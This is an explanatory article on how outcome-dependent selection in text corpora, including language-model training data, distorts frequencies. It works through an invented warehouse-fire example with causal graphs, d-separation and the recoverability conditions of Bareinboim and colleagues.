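# Recovering population statistics from text corpora selected on recorded outcomes

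## The problem: a corpus records some outcomes more often than others

A text corpus is a collection of documents, such as a newspaper archive or the web pages used to train a language model. The number of documents that describe something is a poor guide to how common it is when the decision to write depends on how events turned out, though people often use document counts this way. A local paper reports a warehouse fire but usually prints nothing about a year in which the same warehouse stood undamaged, so fires make up a larger share of the archive than of the town's history. Statisticians met the same problem long ago with patients and survey respondents. Causal inference, the field that studies what we can learn from data about causes and effects, now has formal conditions under which such a sample still determines a fact about the whole population.

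Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often something appears in text and how often it happens in the world. They measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, in which "murdered" appears some 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. Crashes are a better test because official counts exist for comparison. The United States had 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. The web text mentions car crashes 1.75 million times and plane crashes 604,000 times, or 0.4 mentions per car crash and roughly 7,300 per plane crash. These ratios are crude because the text also covers other years, other countries and fiction, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of four orders of magnitude.

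Recent news coverage has the same skew. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu, Our World in Data, 2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people, and its share of *New York Times* coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. The skew was nearly the same in all three outlets despite their different politics, so pooling their coverage would not remove it.

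Properties other than the outcome also affect whether an event is recorded. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, checked two national papers for civil disorders from 1968 and 1969 that newspapers across the United States had recorded. Fewer than half appeared in either paper, and a disorder's intensity, its distance and the size of the city all affected whether it was covered. The baseline also came from newspapers, so the comparison leaves out any disorder that no paper covered.

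### Ten thousand warehouses

The distortion is easy to compute in an invented example. A region has 10,000 warehouses, some with old wiring and some with new. These warehouses are the population, meaning all the units of interest, whether or not anyone wrote about them. Their outcomes over one year are as follows.

| All warehouses | Fire | No fire | Total | Fire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wiring | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5% |
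| New wiring | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 | 1% |
| Both | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 | 1.8% |

The last column shows probabilities, and the first two are conditional. The probability of a fire given old wiring, written P(fire | old), is the fraction of old-wiring warehouses that had a fire, or 100 out of 2,000.

If one of these warehouses burns during the year, a document about it enters the corpus with probability 0.90. If it doesn't burn, the probability is 0.05, since perhaps an inspector files a note or a trade magazine profiles the owner. Each document covers one warehouse for the year and states truthfully what wiring it has and whether it burned, so the corpus can omit whole warehouses but not these details about the ones it includes. In real documents, writers leave out properties as well as whole events. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that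 only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection of images with captions, usefully state a spatial relation such as "left of".

The selection variable S equals 1 for a warehouse that entered the corpus and 0 for one that did not. The recording rule, P(S=1 | v), is the probability that a unit enters the corpus given its combined properties v (here, wiring and fire). Applying this rule to the first table gives the corpus, ignoring random variation in which warehouses are recorded.

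| Warehouses in the corpus | Fire | No fire | Total | Fire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wiring | 90 | 95 | 185 | 48.6% |
| New wiring | 72 | 396 | 468 | 15.4% |
| Both | 162 | 491 | 653 | 24.8% |

One in twenty old-wiring warehouses burns down in a year, but anyone who counts these documents will conclude that nearly half do. The corpus rate is about 15 times too high for new wiring and nearly 14 times too high for the region as a whole.

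The corpus also distorts comparisons between the two kinds of wiring, and the direction of the distortion depends on the measure. In the world, the fire rate for old wiring is five times the rate for new wiring, a difference of 4 percentage points. In the corpus, the ratio shrinks to about 3.2, while the difference grows to 33 points. A reader can't correct for this by assuming that the news exaggerates, because the corpus ratio understates the relative risk of old wiring.

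The first table contains the population distribution, P(v), and the second the corpus distribution, P(v | S=1). One line of probability theory connects them:

$$P(v \mid S=1) = P(v)\cdot\frac{P(S=1 \mid v)}{P(S=1)}$$

The denominator, P(S=1), is the share of all warehouses that reach the corpus, 653 in 10,000 or 6.53%. Fires have a recording probability of 0.90, which is 13.8 times that average, so they make up 24.8% of the corpus but only 1.8% of all warehouses. This distortion arises because the recording rate varies with v. If writers recorded every kind of unit at the same rate, the fraction would equal 1 for every v and the two distributions would match, however few documents there were.

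### Graphs, d-separation and colliders

A detail in the second table needs explaining. Old-wiring warehouses make up 20% of the population and 28% of the corpus, although the recording rule takes no account of wiring. They are over-represented because they burn more often and fires attract writers. A causal graph is a drawing that keeps such indirect connections in order. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect:

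wiring → fire → S

Including S in the graph lets an analyst state assumptions about recording alongside assumptions about the world. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2010) and *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) both take this approach. The warehouse graph has no arrow from wiring to S because we assume that, among warehouses with the same outcome, wiring makes no difference to whether a document appears. The tables support this assumption. Overall, 9.3% of old-wiring warehouses reach the corpus, compared with 5.9% of new-wiring ones, but among warehouses that burned, the figure is 90% for both.

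So wiring and S are related in general and independent once fire is held fixed. The test for finding such independences from the arrows alone, without any numbers, is d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, a set of variables Z blocks a path if either of two things is true:

- the path contains a variable in Z that sends out an arrow along the path;
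- the path contains a variable into which two of its arrows run, and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z. The only path from wiring to S goes through fire, which has an arrow to S, so the path is blocked if Z is fire alone. Wiring and S are then independent given fire, which matches the two 90% figures. If Z is wiring instead, the direct arrow from fire to S stays open, because wiring is not on it.

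That second result defines the problem. Didelez and colleagues use the term "outcome-dependent sampling" for cases where the outcome and S remain dependent whichever other variables are held fixed. For text, "outcome-dependent selection" is a better name. Their standard example is the case-control study, in which medical researchers recruit people who have a disease and others who don't for comparison. The graph is the same as for the warehouses, but the medical researchers decide how many people to take from each group, whereas nobody chose the 0.90 and the 0.05, and usually nobody knows them.

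The second condition in the definition concerns colliders. A collider is a variable with two causes, and it behaves the opposite way from fire in the graph above: the path through it is blocked until one holds the collider fixed. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* has a homely illustration, which corresponds to this graph:

ear infection → clinic visit ← throat infection

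Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 100 have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection, and that the two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic and nobody else does, so the waiting room holds 190 people. Among these patients, 10% of those with an ear infection also have a throat infection, compared with all 90 of those without an ear infection. A doctor who saw only the waiting room would think that each infection protects against the other.

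Every document in a corpus has S=1, and this selection can create associations that don't exist in the population. If writers responded both to fires and to the fame of a warehouse's owner, fame and fire could be unrelated across the region but related in the archive. Selection can also relate the causes of fire to each other, because S is downstream of fire. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that an outcome always has causes that the graph leaves out, which makes it a "virtual collider". Warehouse fires, for instance, can be caused by careless tenants as well as by wiring. Even if careless tenants were equally common in old-wiring and new-wiring buildings across the region, they would generally not be equally common in the two groups within the corpus.

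### What a text predictor learns from the corpus

A text predictor is a model that developers train to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. During training they lower its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that in fact came next. Confident mistakes therefore cost a great deal. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in language models, restates the identity that shows where this leads:

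$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{data}}}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) + \text{const}$$

Here x is the preceding text, y its continuation and π the model's distribution. The left side is the average log loss. On the right, D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. The constant depends only on the data, so the loss can fall only if the model's distribution moves closer to that of the training text.

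Suppose that each warehouse document names the wiring first and the outcome second, and that 90 of the 185 documents that mention "old wiring" go on to report a fire. After "old wiring", a predictor that gives the fire a probability of 48.6% has an average log loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms. A predictor that gives it 5%, the correct rate for actual warehouses, has an average loss of 1.48. Training reduces this loss, so it would move the second predictor away from the correct rate for warehouses and toward the rate in the documents.

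Developers often call a predictor well calibrated when things it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The log loss used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, encourages this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats calibration as a natural consequence of that objective, and notes that models that have only been pretrained are often calibrated, while later reinforcement learning can make them less so. But this is calibration to text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that for the probabilities of sentences to equal the probabilities of events, the training data would have to consist solely of faithful reports, and events would have to appear in them as often as they occur. The warehouse corpus meets the first condition but not the second.

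The 48.6% is the probability of one kind of continuation in one kind of document. If the corpus also contained an insurer's actuarial table, the same predictor might learn to write "5%" in that setting, so a model trained on skewed text does not necessarily represent warehouses in a skewed way. The training objective implies only that the model's word probabilities are estimates of the corpus distribution.

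### Selection, confounding and false reports

Two other faults produce misleading figures, and the remedies for them do nothing about selection.

Confounding occurs when the supposed cause and the outcome share a common cause. Suppose that a building's age determines both its wiring and whether it has a dry timber roof, which catches fire easily. The rates of 5% and 1% in the first table would still be correct as frequencies, but replacing the wiring and keeping the roof would lower the risk by less than the difference between them, because part of that difference came from the roof. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies in medicine, describes such associations as real but not causal, and a complete census of warehouses would contain them in full. The corpus rates of 48.6% and 15.4%, however, are not true of the region's warehouses. As Bareinboim and colleagues stress, an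 experiment would remove the confounding but not the selection. If a fire authority had assigned wiring to buildings at random and the fires had come out as in the first table, the corpus would contain the same 653 documents.

False reporting means that the documents misdescribe what they cover. If writers covered all 10,000 warehouses, there would be no selection. But if they wrongly blamed old wiring for a quarter of the fires in new-wiring buildings, twenty warehouses would move to the wrong row, and the apparent fire rates would be 5.9% for old wiring and 0.75% for new. Sociologists who count protests from newspapers have long separated the two problems. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) calls them selection bias (which events papers choose to cover) and description bias (how truthfully they cover them). The review found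 that the basic facts of covered events tend to be relatively accurate. Accurate documents can still give a wrong rate because of selection. In the original example, all 653 documents are accurate, yet the fire rate for old wiring calculated from them is nearly ten times the true value.

Someone who knows the recording rule can reverse the arithmetic that produced the second table. Dividing the 90 recorded old-wiring fires by 0.90 gives 100, and dividing the 95 uneventful years by 0.05 gives 1,900. Someone who has only the corpus doesn't know the rule and has no trace of the 9,347 warehouses nobody wrote about. They may still know something about the graph, such as that writers ignore wiring, or have a measurement from outside the corpus, such as the fire brigade's count of all fires. A population statistic is recoverable if the corpus distribution, combined with any outside data and stated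 causal assumptions, determines a single value for it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a graphical test for this. Which numbers in the first table can we compute from the second, and under what assumptions?

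## Modelling document creation as a selection variable

The answer depends on what we know about the recording rule. In the warehouse example, the rule's two probabilities (0.90 for a fire and 0.05 for an uneventful year) each depend on what several people and programs do. Someone has to notice what happened at the warehouse, write about it and publish the account. Then a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) has to fetch the page, and the developers' filters have to keep it. Developers can see exactly what a filter deletes by rerunning it, which they can't do with an editor's decision to ignore a quiet year.

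### From warehouse to training corpus

Each stage can have its own indicator, which equals 1 if the unit passes and 0 if it doesn't. The selection variable is their product, so it equals 1 only for units that pass every stage:

$$S = S_{\text{noticed}}\cdot S_{\text{written}}\cdot S_{\text{published}}\cdot S_{\text{crawled}}\cdot S_{\text{kept}}$$

If we number the stages from 1 to 5, the recording rule is a product of pass rates, each taken among the units that got that far:

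$$P(S=1 \mid v)=\prod_{k=1}^{5} P(S_k=1 \mid v,\, S_1=\dots=S_{k-1}=1)$$

Here is one invented way to split the 0.90 and the 0.05.

| Stage | Pass rate, fire | Pass rate, no fire | Fires left | Uneventful years left | Fire rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warehouses | | | 180 | 9,820 | 1.8% |
| Noticed | 1.00 | 0.50 | 180 | 4,910 | 3.5% |
| Written about | 1.00 | 0.80 | 180 | 3,928 | 4.4% |
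| Published | 1.00 | 0.50 | 180 | 1,964 | 8.4% |
| Crawled | 0.90 | 0.50 | 162 | 982 | 14.2% |
| Kept by filters | 1.00 | 0.50 | 162 | 491 | 24.8% |

No stage removes more than half of the uneventful years that reach it, yet the five together remove 95% of them.

No filter contains a rule about fires, but the outcome can still affect whether a filter keeps a document, as in the last row, because it can affect the document's length. Suppose that half of the crawled documents about uneventful years are inspection notes of a line or two. Many pipelines would delete those notes because they are so short. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which documents a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), gives its filter rules as code, the first of which rejects any document with fewer than 50 words. *FLUX* (2026) counts what each filter removed from part of a 2025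 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A minimum word count deleted about 9.0 million of the 12.6 million documents that one group of quality filters removed. Those 9.0 million documents held only 0.11% of the tokens in the sample, so a developer who tracked tokens would hardly notice the rule, even if it deleted most of the documents about uneventful years.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives document counts for a whole data pipeline. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced the number to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass that cut repeated passages left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number.

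An analyst can correct for some filters by reweighting the documents that survive. If a pipeline keeps a random tenth of some type of document, multiplying the surviving count by ten gives a good estimate of the original count. Reweighting cannot correct for a minimum length, which keeps short notes with probability 0 and longer documents with probability 1. Dividing the surviving counts by their probabilities leaves them unchanged and recovers none of the notes. The analyst has to read the rejected pages in the original crawl, which is possible when the crawl is public. In the warehouse example, this would lower the apparent fire rate from 24.8% to 14.2%. The true rate is 1.8%, so most of the distortion comes from earlier stages.

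Crawling is partly documented. *Olmo 3*, for example, reports that its developers' own crawler for academic PDFs started from academic sites, followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. Readers can therefore work out what kinds of pages it would miss, though not what those pages contain. The three human stages have no such documentation. A newspaper may keep some unprinted articles, but nobody can list the things that went unnoticed.

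Even a fully published filter does not give P(S=1 | v), because the filter selects documents and P(S=1 | v) describes the selection of warehouses. *Olmo 3* trains a classifier to score the quality of web pages, using questions and answers and chatbot conversations as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. Someone with a copy of the classifier can score any document. To learn how often it favours burned warehouses over undamaged ones, they would also need to know what people write about each kind, including in the documents that it scores badly.

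Deduplication, the removal of copies, causes a different problem because whether one document is kept depends on the others. When the *Olmo 3* pipeline finds a cluster of nearly identical documents, it keeps only the most recently crawled one. Inspection forms for two warehouses might differ only in the address and fall into the same cluster, and one warehouse would then be missing from the corpus. Recoverability results usually assume that units enter the sample independently, so they are approximations for deduplicated text.

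### From yes or no to amounts of text

A yes-or-no indicator also ignores how much text a unit receives. In the web text that Gordon and Van Durme measured, there were about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash. To allow for this, let W be the amount of text in the corpus about a unit, counted in documents or tokens, and let w(v) be the expected value of W for units of type v. If we pick a random piece of the corpus and look up the unit that it describes, the chance that the unit is of type v is

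$$P_{\text{corpus}}(v)=\frac{w(v)\,P(v)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The denominator is the average of w over the population. If every unit has either one document or none, then w(v) is P(S=1 | v) and the formula reduces to the earlier one for the corpus distribution. Statisticians call the result a weighted distribution. R. A. Fisher used the idea in 1934 for genetic studies, in which a family with several affected children has more chances to be noticed by a doctor, and C. R. Rao developed it into a general theory in 1965.

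Suppose that each recorded warehouse fire produces twenty articles and each recorded uneventful year produces one. The weights are 18 for a fire (0.90 × 20) and 0.05 for an uneventful year. The corpus contains 3,240 articles about fires and 491 about uneventful years, so the apparent fire rate rises from 24.8% to 86.8%. Among warehouses with old wiring, the apparent rate is 95%. The 3,731 articles describe only 653 warehouses, so the extra 3,078 add very little evidence about how often warehouses burn.

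Developers also change the documents' weights. Deduplication reduces twenty copies of one agency story to a single document, but it keeps all of twenty independently written articles. *Upsampling* includes some documents several times. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the bottom 40% of documents by quality score and use the top 5% seven times each. They also tune the mixture of topics to improve the model's test results, which greatly raises the share of science and software. If fire investigations score higher than inspection notes, these steps multiply a difference in weight that the writers had already created.

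The weights show exactly when a conditional probability survives. Let x and y be two properties of a unit, such as its wiring and whether it burned, and let z be everything else about it. The average weight of units with a given x and y is

$$\bar{w}(x,y)=\sum_z w(x,y,z)\,P(z\mid x,y)$$

Adding up the corpus formula over z gives

$$P_{\text{corpus}}(x,y)=\frac{\bar{w}(x,y)\,P(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

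Dividing this by its own sum over y then gives the conditional probability in the corpus:

$$P_{\text{corpus}}(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\bar{w}(x,y)}{\bar{w}(x)},\qquad \bar{w}(x)=\sum_{y}\bar{w}(x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The corpus and population probabilities agree for every y exactly when the fraction is always 1. This happens when the average weight is the same for every y that occurs with that x.

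The condition fails badly for the probability of a fire given the wiring, since the weights are 18 for warehouses that burned and 0.05 for those that didn't. It holds for the probability of old wiring given a fire, because burned warehouses have an average weight of 18 whichever wiring they had. Old-wiring buildings account for 1,800 of the 3,240 articles about fires, or 55.6%, which is the same as their share of the actual fires (100 out of 180).

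The condition concerns average weights, so writers can distort a fire rate even if fires don't affect what they choose to write about. For example, each warehouse with a famous owner might get ten documents and every other warehouse one, whether or not the building burns. If famous owners hold half of the undamaged warehouses but only a tenth of the burned ones, the average weight is 5.5 for undamaged buildings and 1.9 for burned ones, and the corpus will understate the fire rate.

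Dividing every weight by the largest one gives probabilities between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no recording rule with these probabilities would produce the same corpus distribution, so an analyst can keep a single node S in the graph and apply d-separation as before.

### Events, owners, documents and sentences

The arrows into S depend on what the analyst counts as a unit. So far the unit has been one warehouse over one year. If it were one fire, every unit would have burned, so the outcome would no longer vary. S would instead depend on things like the fire's size and its distance from a newsroom, much as coverage of civil disorders did in Myers and Caniglia's study. An analyst could then ask what share of fires involve old wiring, but not how often warehouses burn, because this population contains no undamaged warehouses.

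If the unit is an owner, the number of warehouses the person owns also becomes a cause of S. A single warehouse with new wiring has a 5.85% probability of appearing in the corpus. If recording is independent across buildings, a person who owns ten such warehouses has about a 45% probability of appearing in at least one document. Large owners are therefore over-represented in the corpus, even though the same recording rule applies to every building.

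Developers measure filtering by counting documents. *Olmo 3*, for example, reports that its first filters removed 84.6% of the documents in the crawl, all of which had already passed the first four stages. We can infer little from that figure about how many events the filters removed, because a filter can delete nineteen of twenty articles about a fire and still leave the fire in the corpus, while deleting a single inspection note can remove the only record of a warehouse.

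A text predictor's log loss is an average over tokens rather than documents, so long accounts count for more than short ones. Suppose that, in the original 653 documents, each fire report has twenty sentences about the fire and each magazine profile of an owner has one about the uneventful year. Of the 3,731 relevant sentences, 86.8% are about fires, the same figure as when each fire had twenty separate articles. Few of these sentences would give both the wiring and the outcome, which raises the problem of missing details.

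### Missing details and false ones

In the warehouse example, every document was assumed to give the wiring. If some don't, the unit is in the corpus but its wiring is unknown. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, use bank loans to distinguish this problem from that of missing units. A bank finds out whether someone defaults only if it issues the loan. In one version, the bank's data include the income and spending of people without loans, so only their outcomes are missing. In the other, people without loans are absent from the lending data, and a separate dataset provides income and spending for the whole population.

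Missing-data graphs, which Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl helped to develop, give each variable an indicator for whether its value is recorded. Here R<sub>wiring</sub> equals 1 if the document mentions the wiring, so the analyst sees its true value, and 0 if the document leaves it out, so the analyst sees a blank. Arrows into R<sub>wiring</sub> show what affects whether writers mention the wiring.

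Reporters might mention wiring mainly when it is old, in which case the graph needs an arrow from wiring to R<sub>wiring</sub>. In the original corpus, 162 documents describe fires, 90 in buildings with old wiring and 72 in buildings with new wiring. If reporters mention all of the old wiring but only a quarter of the new, 108 of these documents state the wiring, and it is old in 90 of them. The share of fires with old wiring then appears to be 83%, but the true share is 55.6%. The choice of which warehouses to cover had not distorted this share.

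An analyst can count the 54 fire reports that don't mention wiring. The share of recorded fires in buildings with old wiring must therefore lie between 55.6%, if all 54 buildings had new wiring, and 88.9%, if all had old wiring. The analyst can't do a comparable calculation for warehouses absent from the corpus, because nothing in the corpus shows how many there are.

Misreporting needs another node, for the wiring recorded in the document, with an arrow from the actual wiring. If reporters tend to blame old wiring after a building burns, this node also needs an arrow from fire. An analyst can't count errors in the documents the way they can count blanks, because a false "old wiring" looks just like a true one. Correcting for these errors requires an error rate from another source, such as a check of some reports against building records.

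### Two meanings of "selection node"

Causal graphs use the term "selection node" for two different things, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. In work on selection bias, which Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, describe as the preferential exclusion of samples, S is an effect of the recorded variables, so arrows run into it. Transportability is the study of when a finding from one population holds in another. Its graphs, called selection diagrams, contain square nodes with arrows running out of them. A square node marks a mechanism that differs between the two populations. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, draws both kinds in a set of graphs about pronouns in text. For the warehouses they would be:

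wiring → fire → S (selection bias)

wiring → fire ← ■ (transportability)

Suppose a neighbouring region has the same mix of buildings, but arson there adds one percentage point to both fire rates. A complete census would find 120 fires in old-wiring buildings and 160 in new-wiring ones. The region has more fires, and none are missing from the census. The square node stands for whatever makes the arson rate different.

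The two graphs differ in which statistics stay the same. In the corpus, old-wiring buildings rise from 20% to 28% of all warehouses but remain 55.6% of those that burned. In the neighbouring region, they remain 20% of all warehouses but fall to 42.9% of those that burned. Holding fire fixed blocks the path from wiring to S, but it opens the path from wiring to the square node because fire is a collider in that graph.

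### A causal model of the recorded units

Everything so far assumes that the analyst can draw S and the arrows into it. For the human stages this may be too much to ask. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, offer a way to proceed without that knowledge, as long as the questions concern only the selected units. They work with structural causal models, in which a formula computes each variable from its direct causes and from random inputs that represent everything the model leaves out. In an ordinary model of this kind, the random inputs are independent of one another. Selection can make them dependent, and the *conditioning operation* rebuilds the model in three steps:

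1. merge any random inputs that are dependent among the selected units;
2. replace the probabilities of the inputs with their probabilities among the selected units;
3. remove the selection variable, substituting its formula wherever other variables depend on it.

Their main example is a garage that sees only cars that have failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cars have a dead battery, 50 have a faulty starter and, since the faults are independent, 5 have both. The garage then receives 145 cars: 95 with only a dead battery, 45 with only a faulty starter and 5 with both. A model of all cars implies that a car with a new battery will start 95% of the time. At the garage, a new battery fixes only 95 of the 145 cars, or 66%. The conditioning operation merges the two faults into a single input with the garage's frequencies, and the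 resulting model gives the correct 66%. A mechanic could use this model without thinking about how cars come to the garage.

Chen and colleagues also prove that when selection happens in several stages, conditioning on the stages one at a time, in any order, leads to the same answer to every causal question. A developer could therefore start with a model of the crawled documents and condition on the filters later, without modelling the earlier stages separately.

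The operation first loses the reason why two variables are related. If selection alone relates wiring to careless tenants, the conditioned graph joins the two with a double-headed arrow. This arrow traditionally stands for an unobserved common cause, but Chen and colleagues also use it for selection and for mixtures of the two. They give the example of Covid-19 cases in China and Italy in early 2020, in which patients' ages were related to their countries. Moving to another country doesn't immediately change a person's age, but selection could explain the relation, because the data covered only registered infections and both age and country may affect the risk of infection. The double-headed arrow lets a modeller allow for this selection without working out its details.

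The second loss is more serious for text, because it affects any variable that influences recording, and in the warehouse graph both wiring and fire do. Suppose that the difference in fire rates is entirely due to the wiring, and that new wiring would have prevented 80 of the 100 fires in old-wiring buildings and caused none. What would the fire rate for those buildings have been with new wiring? There are three possible answers:

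- Among all 2,000 buildings there would have been 20 fires, a rate of 1%.
- Among the 185 that the corpus actually records, 18 of the 90 fires would still have happened, a rate of 9.7%.
- If writers had then covered the rewired buildings by the usual rule, they would have recorded 18 fires and 99 uneventful years, a rate of 15.4%.

The conditioned model gives the second answer. It holds the recorded buildings fixed and changes their wiring afterwards, but new wiring would also have changed which buildings writers covered. Chen and colleagues therefore mark the causes of selection as variables the user should not intervene on, and they prove that, in general, no ordinary structural causal model can give the third answer for such variables. They do not address the first answer, because their method is for the selected units. To recover the 1% from the corpus, an analyst has to keep S in the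 graph and make assumptions about what causes it.

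## What can be recovered from the corpus alone

How much those assumptions achieve depends on which arrows run into S. Bareinboim and colleagues made the question exact in 2014 by comparing possible worlds. Take a causal graph that includes S, and call a distribution compatible with it if the distribution has every independence that the graph implies. Then P(y | x) is s-recoverable if, for every two compatible distributions P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub>,

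$$P_1(v \mid S=1)=P_2(v \mid S=1)>0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P_1(y\mid x)=P_2(y\mid x)$$

In words, any two worlds that fit the graph and produce the same corpus must also agree on P(y | x). If two such worlds disagree, no method can recover the right value from the corpus in both. The ">0" means that every combination of properties must have some chance of being in the corpus. If writers never covered buildings with new wiring, no document would provide evidence about their 1% fire rate, whatever the graph.

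Checking every pair of worlds is impossible, but Theorem 1 of the same paper replaces the search with one d-separation test. P(y | x) is s-recoverable if and only if X d-separates S from Y in the graph.

The "if" direction follows from the definition of conditional independence. If S and Y are independent given X, then once we know x, knowing that a unit was recorded adds no information about y. So P(y | x) = P(y | x, S=1), and we can compute the right-hand side by counting documents.

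The "only if" half is harder to prove because it has to rule out every other method. Elsewhere in causal inference, there are often other options when a simple independence test fails. For example, some treatment effects that fail the backdoor criterion, the usual test for estimating them from observational data, can still be computed another way. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for every graph that fails the independence test here, one can construct two worlds with the same corpus but different values of P(y | x), so no method can recover P(y | x) from the corpus alone.

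### Two worlds with the same corpus

The smallest graph that fails is X → Y → S, which is the warehouse graph. Lemma 1 of the paper gives the construction. Let X and Y each take two values. In the first world everything except recording is a fair coin, so P(y | x) = 1/2 whatever x is. Writers record a unit with probability α if y is true and β if it is false, where α and β differ and both lie strictly between 0 and 1. In the corpus,

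$$P_1(y\mid x,S=1)=\frac{\alpha\cdot\tfrac12}{\alpha\cdot\tfrac12+\beta\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

In the second world, writers ignore Y and record every unit at the same rate, so the corpus has the same distribution as the population. We choose a population that matches the first world's corpus, so the two corpora are identical. However, P(y | x) is 1/2 in the first world and α/(α+β) in the second. With the warehouse probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the second value is 94.7%.

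The same construction works for the warehouses themselves. Here is the original region next to an invented alternative.

| | Original region | Alternative region |
|---|---|---|
| Old-wiring warehouses | 2,000 | 2,833 |
| Fires among them | 100 (5%) | 1,378 (48.6%) |
| New-wiring warehouses | 8,000 | 7,167 |
| Fires among them | 80 (1%) | 1,103 (15.4%) |
| Chance of recording a fire | 0.90 | 0.0653 |
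| Chance of recording an uneventful year | 0.05 | 0.0653 |
| Old-wiring documents (fire, no fire) | 90, 95 | 90, 95 |
| New-wiring documents (fire, no fire) | 72, 396 | 72, 396 |

The original region, where fires are rare and writers seek them out, could produce exactly the same 653 documents as the alternative, where nearly half of all old-wiring buildings burn every year and writers are equally likely to cover a building whether or not it burns.

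Even-handed recording is consistent with the graph, because an arrow from fire to S permits an effect without requiring one. The argument also holds when fire does affect recording. Let r be the recording probability for a fire divided by the one for an uneventful year. The odds of fire are the number of cases with a fire divided by the number without one, which is 90/95 in the old-wiring documents. Selection multiplied the region's odds by r, so the region's odds are (90/95)/r. The fire rate for old wiring is 5% if r is 18 and 32% if r is 2, and fire affects recording in both cases. If writers preferred quiet years by 18 to 1, the rate is 94.5%. Without assumptions about r, the documents are compatible with any rate strictly between 0 and 100%, because some value of r fits each one.

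Bareinboim and colleagues give the general proof in a supplement. It also uses a second world with no arrows into S, and it covers outcomes that affect S directly and those that affect it through a chain of other variables. In the construction for chains, each extra link makes the gap between the two worlds about five times smaller but never closes it. So a statistic that fails the test can still be nearly right in a particular corpus, but this isn't guaranteed.

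The proof also has to cover links that run through the causes of Y, and these are easy to overlook. Suppose that writers choose warehouses by district alone. District also affects which wiring a building has, and so does an owner's neglect of maintenance, which causes fires too. Besides the arrow from wiring to fire, the graph then contains this path:

S ← district → wiring ← neglect → fire

In this example, writers ignore wiring, neglect and fires when choosing what to write about. But wiring is a collider on the path between fires and inclusion in the corpus, so holding wiring fixed opens that path. The fire rate for old wiring therefore fails the test for recovery from the corpus alone.

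For example, suppose half of the 2,000 warehouses with old wiring are in the city, where only neglectful owners have kept it. The other half are in the countryside, where 500 have neglectful owners and 500 have careful ones. If 6% of the warehouses with neglectful owners and 2% of those with careful owners burn, there are 100 fires, the usual 5%. If writers cover half of the city warehouses and a tenth of the rural ones, their 600 documents record 34 fires, or 5.7%.

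The error is small, and the analyst can avoid it by estimating the rate separately for each district. The corpus gives the correct rate for old wiring within each district, 6% in the city and 4% in the countryside, because holding district fixed blocks the path. Averaging these into the overall 5% requires the true number of old-wiring buildings in each district, which has to come from outside the corpus.

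### Can the texts show that selection happened?

A reader could not detect the selection bias from the 653 documents alone. Any combination of wiring and fires could be the true state of some region, so it is always possible that the writers chose cases without bias and the documents match the region. Bareinboim and Pearl conclude that selection bias can hardly ever be detected, in experiments or in observational data.

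The exceptions need more variables. Selection can leave a pattern of independences that would otherwise arise only by numerical coincidence. One such pattern, which Bareinboim and colleagues mention in a footnote citing Zhang (2008), is a closed loop of four or more related variables with no direct links across it.

Suppose warehouses stand in groups of four around square yards, and each owner tosses a coin to choose red or white paint. A magazine prints photographs of some yards, and each pair of neighbouring warehouses with different colours halves a yard's chance of being printed. A given pair of neighbours matches in 50% of all yards but in 68% of the printed photographs. In the photographs, warehouses at opposite corners match 61% of the time, but their colours are independent given the colours of the two warehouses between them.

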